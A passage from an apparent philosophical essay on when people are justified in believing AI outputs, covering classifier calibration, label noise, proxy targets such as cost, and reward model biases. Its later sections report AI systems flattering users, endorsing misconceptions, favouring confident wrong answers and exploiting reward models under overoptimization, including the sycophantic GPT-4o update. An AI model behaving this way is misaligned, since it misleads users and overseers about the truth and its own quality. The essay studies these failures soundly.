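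Choosing a category doesn't settle whether anyone may believe the output by default. Suppose Rosa's clinic puts a chatbot in front of its mole classifier. The screen used to read "malignant" and now reads "I'm sorry, but this looks like a melanoma, and you should see a doctor this week." The new message meets Freiman's conditions for AI-testimony much better than the old one, but the same score produced both, and the new one is no more likely to be right. If Rosa needed evidence about the classifier before the change, she still needs it.

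A chatbot that really considers objections and corrects itself is a stronger candidate for the Acceptance Principle, because it does some of what rational sources do. But Burge's argument also needs a step from rationality to truth. A long history of depending on one another's word may support that step for people, while for a chatbot the step depends on what its developers trained it to do. A system trained to give answers that people like could be intelligible and responsive without being especially truthful.

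### Lange on weighing an output

People who are entitled to believe an output still have to decide what to do with everything else they know. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers systems that have proved more reliable than the people using them. On a view Lange calls AI preemptionism, users should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict. The argument is that if a program is right more often than a doctor, a doctor who mixes in her own opinion will sometimes overrule it, and may well be wrong more often than if she had just agreed with it.

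Lange thinks this goes too far. Even an excellent system may have missed something the user knows, and its record makes it easy to assume that it has taken everything into account. A user who always defers also can no longer tell when the system has gone wrong. An opaque system usually gives no reasons, so a doctor who discards her own reasons has none to work with.

Lange's alternative is that an output should count as one reason among others. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

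- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, they should defer. Suppose an app labels a dark patch under Rosa's toenail "malignant", and she remembers dropping a brick on that toe last week. The photograph doesn't show the brick, so she has a reason of the fourth kind. She should take the injury into account without dismissing the label, because a person can have both a bruise and a melanoma.

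Lange is surely right in principle, since somebody who weighs all the evidence correctly gains nothing by ignoring some of it. But the preemptionist's point is that people weigh evidence badly. A doctor who overrules a good program on a hunch may do more harm than one who never overrules it, and she could easily use the fourth condition to justify doing so. Which policy leads to more true beliefs is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between dermatologists and patients.

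Lange's default also differs from Burge's, which lets people rely on memory or a stranger's word without first having evidence that it is reliable. Lange recommends deferring only to systems that have been shown to be reliable, and thinks few current ones will easily meet that standard, though some medical imaging programs come close.

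## What a classifier trained on labels is reliable about

Lange recommends deferring to systems that have proved reliable. Testers usually measure a classifier's reliability by comparing its outputs with labels produced in the same way as the training labels. A good result shows that the program predicts those labels well, but whether it is also right about moles depends on how people arrived at the labels.

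### The loss that training reduces

Training needs a measure of how bad a score is, given the recorded label. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss. Let y be 1 if the label is "malignant" and 0 if it is "benign", and let v be the program's score, between 0 and 1. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give the formula as

loss = y × log(1/v) + (1 − y) × log(1/(1 − v))

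For a lesion labelled malignant, only the first term contributes to the loss. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

Suppose that many lesions look exactly alike to the program, and 80 per cent of them carry the label "malignant". The program has to give them all the same score. Its average loss is 0.50 if that score is 0.8, but 0.53 if it is 0.7 and 0.93 if it is 0.99. In general, if a proportion q of the lesions carry the label, the average loss is

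q × log(1/v) + (1 − q) × log(1/(1 − v))

The slope of this expression is (1 − q)/(1 − v) − q/v, which is zero only when v = q. So a classifier with the lowest possible average loss returns the probability that an image like this one has the label "malignant". The loss has no term for the true state of the lesion.

Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. When they use one to grade forecasters, they call it a proper scoring rule, because forecasters can expect the best grade by stating the probability they believe. The squared error (y − v)², known as the Brier score, is also proper, but the plain distance |y − v| is not. If rain is 80 per cent likely, a forecast of v has an expected distance of 0.8(1 − v) + 0.2v, or 0.8 − 0.6v. This is lowest when v is 1, so the forecaster does best by saying that rain is certain. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) uses the same property of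 cross-entropy and the Brier score for any number of categories, provided the model can represent the true probabilities.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score it gives, the proportion of cases with the label roughly matches the score. For example, about 40 per cent of the cases it scores 0.4 have the label. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. If a tenth of a clinic's lesions are labelled "malignant", a program that returns 0.1 for every picture is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one lesion from another.

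The ideal classifier is calibrated, but real classifiers only approximate that ideal. Błasiok and colleagues describe two equally common groups that differ in a single measurement. In one group it is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and in the other from −1 to 3. A value between −1 and 1 is equally likely to come from either group, so the correct probability throughout that range is exactly one half. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it gives the wrong probabilities even after training has minimized its loss.

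Błasiok and colleagues prove that a classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for adjusting its scores, such as turning every 0.9 into 0.8, would reduce its average loss. They also suggest, with an informal argument, that large modern networks are often well calibrated because training has already made such easy improvements. However, an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated.

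Calibration here means calibration to the labels. If annotators mislabel a certain kind of harmless mole as "malignant" nine times out of ten, the ideal classifier gives such moles a score of 0.9 and still counts as perfectly calibrated.

### Where truth enters

The probability that the ideal classifier learns can be written as a sum over the true states of the lesion:

P(labelled malignant | image) = P(labelled malignant | malignant, image) × P(malignant | image) + P(labelled malignant | benign, image) × P(benign | image)

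The line "|" means "given". Each product multiplies the probability that the lesion is in a certain state by the probability that annotators label a lesion in that state malignant. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) puts the annotators' probabilities in a table called the noise transition matrix, which can differ from image to image. If annotators never make mistakes, their first probability is 1 and their second is 0, so the sum reduces to the probability that the lesion is malignant.

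If annotators make mistakes, the labels alone can't separate those mistakes from real variation among the cases. For a given kind of lesion, a score of 0.8 could mean that four in five are malignant and annotators labelled them all correctly, or that all are malignant and annotators missed a fifth of them. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

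### A thousand lesions

Suppose annotators label pictures of 1,000 lesions, 100 of which are malignant. They label 80 of the malignant lesions and 45 of the 900 benign ones "malignant". That gives 125 "malignant" labels and 875 "benign" ones, and 935 of the labels are correct.

The annotators' mistakes might follow visible features. For example, they might always miss pale melanomas and always mistake a certain kind of dark, crusty growth for cancer. A classifier can learn these habits as easily as any other pattern in the pictures. If it copies them exactly, it agrees with every label but is right about only 93.5 per cent of the lesions. Of its 125 "malignant" verdicts, 80 (64 per cent) are right.

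Suppose the annotators' mistakes are random, as if they sometimes pressed the wrong key, and the image always shows whether a lesion is malignant. The ideal classifier then learns that the probability of a "malignant" label is 0.8 (80/100) for malignant lesions and 0.05 (45/900) for benign ones. If it calls a lesion malignant whenever this probability is above 0.5, it classifies every lesion correctly.

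| Annotators' mistakes | Agreement with the labels | Agreement with the truth | "Malignant" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow visible features, and the classifier copies them | 100% | 93.5% | 64% |
| Random, and the image settles the truth | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

A test against the annotators' labels would therefore rank the two classifiers in the wrong order.

Even the classifier with perfect verdicts has misleading scores. Every lesion it scores at 0.8 is malignant, so a doctor who read that score as the chance of cancer would underestimate the risk. The verdicts can also be wrong if the image doesn't settle whether a lesion is malignant. A lesion with a 60 per cent chance of being malignant gets a score of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is the threshold. The classifier therefore calls a lesion benign when its chance of being malignant is between 50 and 60 per cent,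 although it is more likely to be malignant. Someone who knew the annotators' error rates could correct for this, but finding those rates usually requires another source of evidence about the lesions.

When labelling mistakes depend on visible features, it may be impossible to correct for them. In the first version of the example, the labels indicate the wrong category for 65 lesions, or 6.5 per cent of the total. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with two categories, no method that learns only from such labels can be guaranteed to avoid more than half of this kind of error. Avoiding even half would require knowing which lesions had untrustworthy labels and guessing at random on those. They also show that ordinary training, which ignores the possibility of mistakes, comes close to the best guarantee available.

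### Whether real mistakes are random

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, deliberately corrupted the labels on pictures of bowel tissue, which fall into nine categories. They compared random mistakes with mistakes that depended on the image, so that the wrong labels tended to be plausible. At an error rate of 50 per cent, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy reached a best accuracy of 93.8 per cent with random mistakes and 76.6 per cent with image-dependent ones.

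By the end of training, however, accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent with random mistakes and 57 per cent with plausible ones. An ideal classifier can't learn which individual pictures have random errors, because nothing about a new picture would predict them. But a large network that sees the same pictures repeatedly can memorise their labels, including the wrong ones. Developers therefore need to stop training in time or use a method that limits memorising.

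Doctors' mistakes about skin lesions don't seem to be random. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs on a large public collection of images and found 823 images that all of them misclassified. If each network's mistakes had fallen on images at random, there would have been about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then looked at 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right. Their diagnoses matched the recorded label 30 per cent of the time on the images the networks got wrong and 66 per cent of the time on the ones they got right.

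Faulty labels probably don't explain this. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 difficult images, and laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed 245 of them. Some of the images were blurred and would be hard for anyone. The dermatologists also disagreed with one another more about the difficult images, so they weren't all making the same mistake. Still, if dermatologists had labeled the training images by eye, many of their errors would have been on the same kinds of image, and a classifier could have learned those errors. A dermatologist's agreement with a program is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two tend to misjudge the same images.

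### Reliable about the label or about the mole

Reliabilists are interested in how often a process leads to true beliefs. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the probability that a belief based on a model's output is true with the model's accuracy over the relevant situations, which is correct only if accuracy means agreement with the truth. If Rosa's app is the classifier that copies the annotators, it scores 100 per cent when tested against their labels, but her belief that a mole is malignant comes from a process that is right 64 per cent of the time. On Goldman's theory, her justification depends on the lower figure, whether or not anyone has measured it. If she believed only that the annotators would have called her mole malignant, she would be right every time, so the same output can justify that belief without justifying the belief that the mole is malignant.

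Durán's version of reliabilism is more exposed to this problem. His 2023 paper, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, says little about truth and does not treat the reliability indicators as conducive to it. Taken alone, that account might count the copying classifier as reliable because it does well on technical measures. Durán's 2025 chapter requires outputs to be mostly true, but then a score against labels indicates reliability only to the extent that the labels are right.

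Theories that appeal to learning or function have a similar difficulty. On Graham's account, the most obvious candidate for the classifier's function is matching the labels, just as a reward model's is matching approval. People can be in this position too. A dermatologist who learned from biopsies got feedback on whether the biopsied moles were in fact malignant. If she learned only from a senior colleague's opinions, a mole may look malignant to her because it is the kind he would have called malignant.

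Internalists will say that the annotators' mistakes make no difference to Rosa's justification as long as she is unaware of them. She acquires an undercutting defeater if she learns that the annotators worked from photographs and often mistook crusty growths for cancer, and that her own mole is crusty. The defeater's strength depends on what else she knows, such as whether a later test compared the app with biopsies.

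The inferential view deals with the problem most directly, by adding a premise. Idris needs reason to believe that the program predicts the labels and also that the labels are usually right about moles like his. A report that a program is "95 per cent accurate" supports the second premise only if it also explains how the testers established the right answers. Most patients will have to rely on a clinic or regulator to have asked how this was done.

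A default entitlement to believe the output would cover the claim displayed. Rosa's screen shows "malignant", not "annotators would probably have called this malignant", so the entitlement would apply to the claim the program is less reliable about. Defenders of entitlement can count information about bad labels as a reason to doubt the output, but someone who never receives that information would keep the entitlement.

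If an AI system with a built-in classifier recommends surgery when a lesion gets a high score, it is using the score as information about cancer. One could try to avoid the problem by interpreting the system as believing that annotators would call the lesion malignant, which is nearly always true when the score is high. But it would be strange to make the system's beliefs accurate this way, because what annotators would say has so little to do with how the system uses the score.

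### Cost in place of illness

Labels can mislead even when they are recorded correctly. The best-known case is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that the program was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the patient's need.

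The program was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. It was badly calibrated for health. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they faced obstacles to getting care and received worse treatment when they got it. A program that predicted costs correctly therefore had to underestimate how ill Black patients were compared with White patients.

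The number of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy for health, since people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. They also trained new programs to predict different targets for the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7 per cent when it was chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each program was reasonably good at predicting the others' targets, so an ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the difference.

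A doctor who believed, based on this score, that a patient would be expensive to treat was relying on a well-calibrated source. The doctor would have had much weaker grounds for believing that a Black patient and a White patient with equal scores were equally ill.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses a simulation to show that errors that differ between groups can distort an estimate more than a larger number of random errors. Three imaginary annotators record harmful side effects in a drug trial. The first makes random mistakes, which make the drug's estimated effect on side effects somewhat too small, at 0.62. The other two are more accurate overall. One of them overlooks side effects mainly among patients who took the drug, and the resulting estimate of 0.37 makes the drug look much safer than it is. The other overlooks them mainly among patients who didn't take it, which raises the estimate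 to 1.43 and makes the drug look much more dangerous than it is.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key can also make a system look worse than it is. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and compared their results with solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each time Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

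Astra is a language model with tools, not a classifier trained on these solutions. But if developers had trained it on the uncorrected solutions, they would have trained it away from right answers.

Chandra and colleagues could correct the key because a calculation can be checked independently of who did it. But disagreement prompted the second look, so if Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nothing would have drawn attention to it. Shared mistakes are unlikely to have happened often by chance, since the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. They could have happened if both relied on the same faulty formula, or if the expert had used AI to help with the solution, as some did.

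The risk of shared mistakes is greater when a classifier's training labels and the test answers come from the same collection. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a classifier. The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent when their answers were checked against labels from the public collection it had been trained on. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy by the panel's grades rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which could easily have been chance.

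The safer conclusion is that the classifier's apparent benefit depended on whose labels counted as correct. This doesn't show that the panel was right and the public labels wrong, because the panel's members often disagreed before they discussed the images, and they tended to give higher grades than the original readers.

Some of these knees may also have no correct label, because the boundary between a healthy joint and early arthritis is partly a convention. *Position* (2026) argues that people construct every "ground truth" used in machine learning, and that a model's reliability is always relative to where and how they did so. That is a good reason to ask how people made a set of labels, but sometimes there is more to get right than matching the labels. People decide what to call melanoma and how to look for it, but whether a particular mole will spread doesn't depend on their labels.

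### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers can check a system without relying on anyone's reading of an image by waiting to see who becomes ill. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that did this after randomly assigning nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, according to Lund University, a program marked suspicious areas on the mammograms and gave each one a risk score that helped determine whether one or two radiologists would read it. In the other group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

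The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got a clear result.

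Counting interval cancers reveals some mistakes that a comparison with radiologists' readings would hide. If the program and the radiologists all miss a tumour, their readings agree, but the tumour may still be diagnosed a year later. The count is imperfect because a slow-growing cancer that everyone missed might not be diagnosed within two years, and some interval cancers may have been too small to see, or not yet present, when the woman was screened.

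Gommers and colleagues measured how well radiologists do when they use the program, not how often the program is right by itself. The radiologists could ignore its marks, and the benefit may have come partly from the way it directed their attention. A woman who receives a clear result from a clinic that screens in the same way can cite the trial to support her belief that she doesn't have breast cancer. If the clinic sent out the program's results without using radiologists, the trial would give her much less support.

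## What a reward model's score indicates

A classifier's label can be true or false, so a patient who trusts an app that displays "malignant" knows what to believe. A reward model returns a number, such as 2.3, and a number alone is neither true nor false. Suppose a language model writes two answers to a question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a reward model scores answer A at 2.3 and answer B at 1.1. A developer who sees the scores might come to believe any of the following:

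- Raters would probably prefer A to B.
- A is the better answer.
- What A says about rice is true, or at least more likely to be true than what B says.

Of the three questions about answer A, whether raters would prefer it is closest to what the reward model learned. Whether A is better depends on what makes an answer good, which might include being clear, kind or brief, and whether it is true depends on the facts about rice.

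Some theories of justification are hard to apply to a reward model's score. Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles people to believe claims presented as true, but a score doesn't present a claim. Phenomenal conservatism, which bases justification on how things seem, has a similar difficulty with an AI system's internal scores. A high score can lead a system to send an answer without the answer seeming true to it, just as dread can keep someone out of coffee shops without making it seem wrong to drink coffee there. Reliabilists have less trouble because they can ask how often each belief in the list is true when the scores favour A.

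### From comparisons to scores

Training has to turn many choices between pairs of answers into scores. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from their results. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function. The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A leads by 1 point, and 95 per cent if A leads by 3 points. The rice answers differ by 1.2 points, so about 77 per cent of raters should prefer A. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the raters' choices, so the ideal reward model would predict exactly how often raters choose A.

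Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that the formula assumes each answer has a fixed value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks whichever answer comes out higher. It also assumes that the differences between these biases follow a particular bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. So the method can average out raters' biases only if they don't tend to favour the same kind of answer. If nearly all raters favour long answers, the reward model will treat length as part of an answer's value.

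Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to both rice scores would leave every prediction unchanged. Raters normally compare answers to the same question, so their choices would fit just as well if every answer about rice scored 10 points higher and the scores for tax answers stayed the same. A score of 2.3 for an answer about rice and 0.9 for one about tax therefore gives no reason to think the rice answer is better. In practice a single network scores both, which may limit how far the two scales can shift relative to each other, but the comparisons don't fix how they are related. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in limiting raters to one question at a time. Comparisons across questions would link the scales, but it is hard to say what a rater would be judging when choosing between advice on rice and advice on tax.

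If two answers are both false, a reward model will still probably score one higher than the other, so a higher score does not show that an answer is good.

### A wrong answer in a better tone

Suppose being correct adds 1.0 to an answer's score, a confident tone adds 1.5, and nothing else affects the score. Suppose too that these numbers match the raters' preferences exactly.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
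| Correct and confident | 2.5 |
| Wrong and confident | 1.5 |
| Correct and hedged | 1.0 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0 |

These raters favour correct answers, choosing them 73 per cent of the time when both answers have the same tone. But a correct, hedged answer scores 0.5 less than a wrong, confident one, and raters prefer the correct answer in that pairing only 38 per cent of the time. A reward model that has learned their preferences perfectly will always score the wrong, confident answer higher. More comparisons from the same raters would not change this ranking.

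If tone is unrelated to correctness and half of all answers are hedged, the reward model ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in three-quarters of such pairs. A developer who always believes that the higher-scoring answer is correct will therefore be wrong a quarter of the time, but would always be right to believe only that most raters would prefer it. The app that copied its annotators' mistakes similarly matched what people would say, even when it was false.

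A developer who reads both answers may notice that one merely sounds more confident, which would undercut the belief that it is correct. An AI system that receives only the two scores lacks this defeater.

### How reward models treat doubt

A response's tone can affect its score, although doubt may lower the score more than confidence raises it. In tests described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. Human raters also tended to reject hedged text but slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models favour answers with a high confidence rating attached.

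Newer reward models have the same weakness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with known answers. They put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and left the wrong answer plain. The models' accuracy in ranking the correct answer higher fell by 22.6 per cent on average. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

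Fein and colleagues reduced this penalty without collecting new ratings. They compared a network's internal activity for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and removed that component from the activity before the network calculated its score. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 per cent. So developers can correct some biases after training if they know which ones to look for.

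Marking down doubt is partly reasonable. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2 per cent, so a hedge was some evidence of a mistake. But 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a confident tone was poor evidence of truth. A rater or reward model that relies on tone will do better than chance overall but will unfairly mark down careful, correct answers.

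Reward models can also mispredict what raters prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list, changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The scores of four reward models went against the majority's preference in 39.4 per cent of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases involving vagueness or jargon. They matched the majority much more often on lists, which both the scores and the people tended to favour.

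The bias probably comes partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators had chosen the answer in list form 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with more jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated cues of this kind. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with a higher reward model score (0.36 on average) but with a slightly lower chance that people preferred the answer (−0.12). Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always marked as the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5 per cent on average, but for flattery it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent because the correction went too far.

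So even the belief that raters would prefer A needs some support. The Bradley-Terry formula gives what a perfectly trained model would predict, and real models can differ from it systematically.

### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Developers usually use a reward model's scores to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes many answers and developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more common. Both methods favor answers that the reward model overrates, as well as those it correctly rates highly.

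Suppose the correct reply to a legal question is "probably, but it depends on your contract". A language model gives this hedged reply 95 per cent of the time and a confident, wrong one 5 per cent of the time. With the scores in the table, the wrong reply always scores higher, so the best-scoring of n replies is wrong whenever at least one of them is wrong. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 per cent for a single reply, 40 per cent for 10 and 92 per cent for 50. An ordinary accuracy test would do little to reveal the problem, because the reward model would rank a wrong reply above a correct one in only 9.5 per cent of random pairs.

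The test result applies to random pairs, but the developer's belief is about a reply that was chosen for its score. An AI system that picks its answers with a built-in scoring component is always in this position, because it sends only the answers that score highest. Drafting more answers before choosing might make it less justified in believing that its choice was right, at least on a reliabilist view.

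The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings would have cost too much, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then selected answers with a smaller model and scored those answers with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

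For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Training the reward model on more comparisons gave better results and a smaller decline.

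Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall in quality. If a score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. Selecting for higher scores then still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the scores. For quality to fall, the errors must have some other pattern, as in the legal example, where the highest scores all belong to wrong replies.

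*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, the possible gain grows roughly as

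√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, stronger selection brings no further gain and may do harm. This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best answer in a collection stands out only slightly more as the collection grows. On the simplest reading of the formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the greatest possible gain by only about 40 per cent. Results from experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on M.

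Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, so both sets of experiments measure how well the selected answers satisfy another reward model. The results could be better or worse if the answers were judged on whether they are true.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. A language model labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Raters also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.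 No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used in training Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. These agreeing answers were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

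In another test, a language model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers about each misconception, and the answer that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest was selected. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. A selector that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25 per cent, so in many cases a sycophantic answer scored higher than an available truthful one. With an ordinary language model, however, selecting answers by the same scores reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

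Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, help explain these mixed results. For each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophantic answers more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so a single figure for all questions would hide the ones on which selection does harm.

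Their mathematics also shows that the group a question belongs to depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing reply winning, not on which reply a majority of raters prefer. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's chance of winning and its chance of losing. Suppose raters compare agreeing and correcting replies in ten equally common pairings. In nine, the agreeing reply wins 60 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41. In the tenth, it is so absurd that it wins only 1 per cent of the time, which gives −4.6. The average is about −0.1, so agreeing replies get the lower average score although they usually win.

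Better reward models can still favour a wrong answer when the user suggests it. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing a component of the network's activity had worked for hedging but didn't work here, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Agreement is often a good sign, since users are often right.

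Language models trained after such methods became common show the effect too. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Before developers trained them to be assistants, the models rarely dropped a stated answer because the user objected. Every later version did drop answers for that reason. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Reward models may not be the only cause, because the later training includes imitation of example answers as well as training on preferences.

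A sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how users' approval can mislead a system's developers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

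OpenAI's update had done well in tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. If the update had made the model better at winning approval, the model would be expected to do well in a test of approval. The experts' unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

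### Benchmarks for reward models

A developer who follows the inferential view will want evidence about the reward model, and can start with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 1,865 questions, most of them from real users. In most of the test, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would pick the good one 25 per cent of the time. The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 84.6 per cent on factual accuracy and 77.6 on mathematics, but only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as to answer without using the letter "u".

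Most of these questions test whether an answer is right or suitable, which is closer to what a user wants to know than whether raters liked it. But the factual labels come from two language models that had to agree, so mistakes they share would remain.

One part of the benchmark tests whether the size of the gap between two answers' scores is informative. The question "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and raters might like "red" more than "green". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than any gap among the correct answers. If it isn't, a 1-point gap might mean that the lower-scored answer is wrong, or only that raters like it less.

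High benchmark scores don't guarantee good results from selection. Fein and colleagues reported that the reward model then leading RewardBench 2 favoured users' wrong suggestions 31 per cent of the time on questions it could otherwise get right. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models when used for training. According to Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 predicts the results of best-of-n selection much better, but in reinforcement learning the results also depend on whether the reward model and the language model come from the same family.

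A reward model's 84 per cent accuracy on a benchmark doesn't by itself justify a developer's confidence in the highest-scoring of a thousand drafts, because the benchmark's answers weren't selected for scoring highly with that model. The developer needs a further premise, that the model is still accurate on answers selected this way, and can support it by checking a sample of winning drafts by some means other than their scores.

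### Changing the target

Developers can make a reward model score something other than approval, sometimes without retraining it. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation they gave the Claude 2 reward model, its scores favored truthful answers more often.

Another option is to use better judges. A forum post, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, describes a language model trained to match human experts' ratings of criticisms of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety, where nobody can look up the answer. Before training, the model gave top marks to 29 per cent of the worthless criticisms written by other language models in one test set, and to 10 per cent of those written by people. After training, it gave top marks to none of them. The improvement persisted after rewording, so it didn't come merely from memorising the style of the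 examples.

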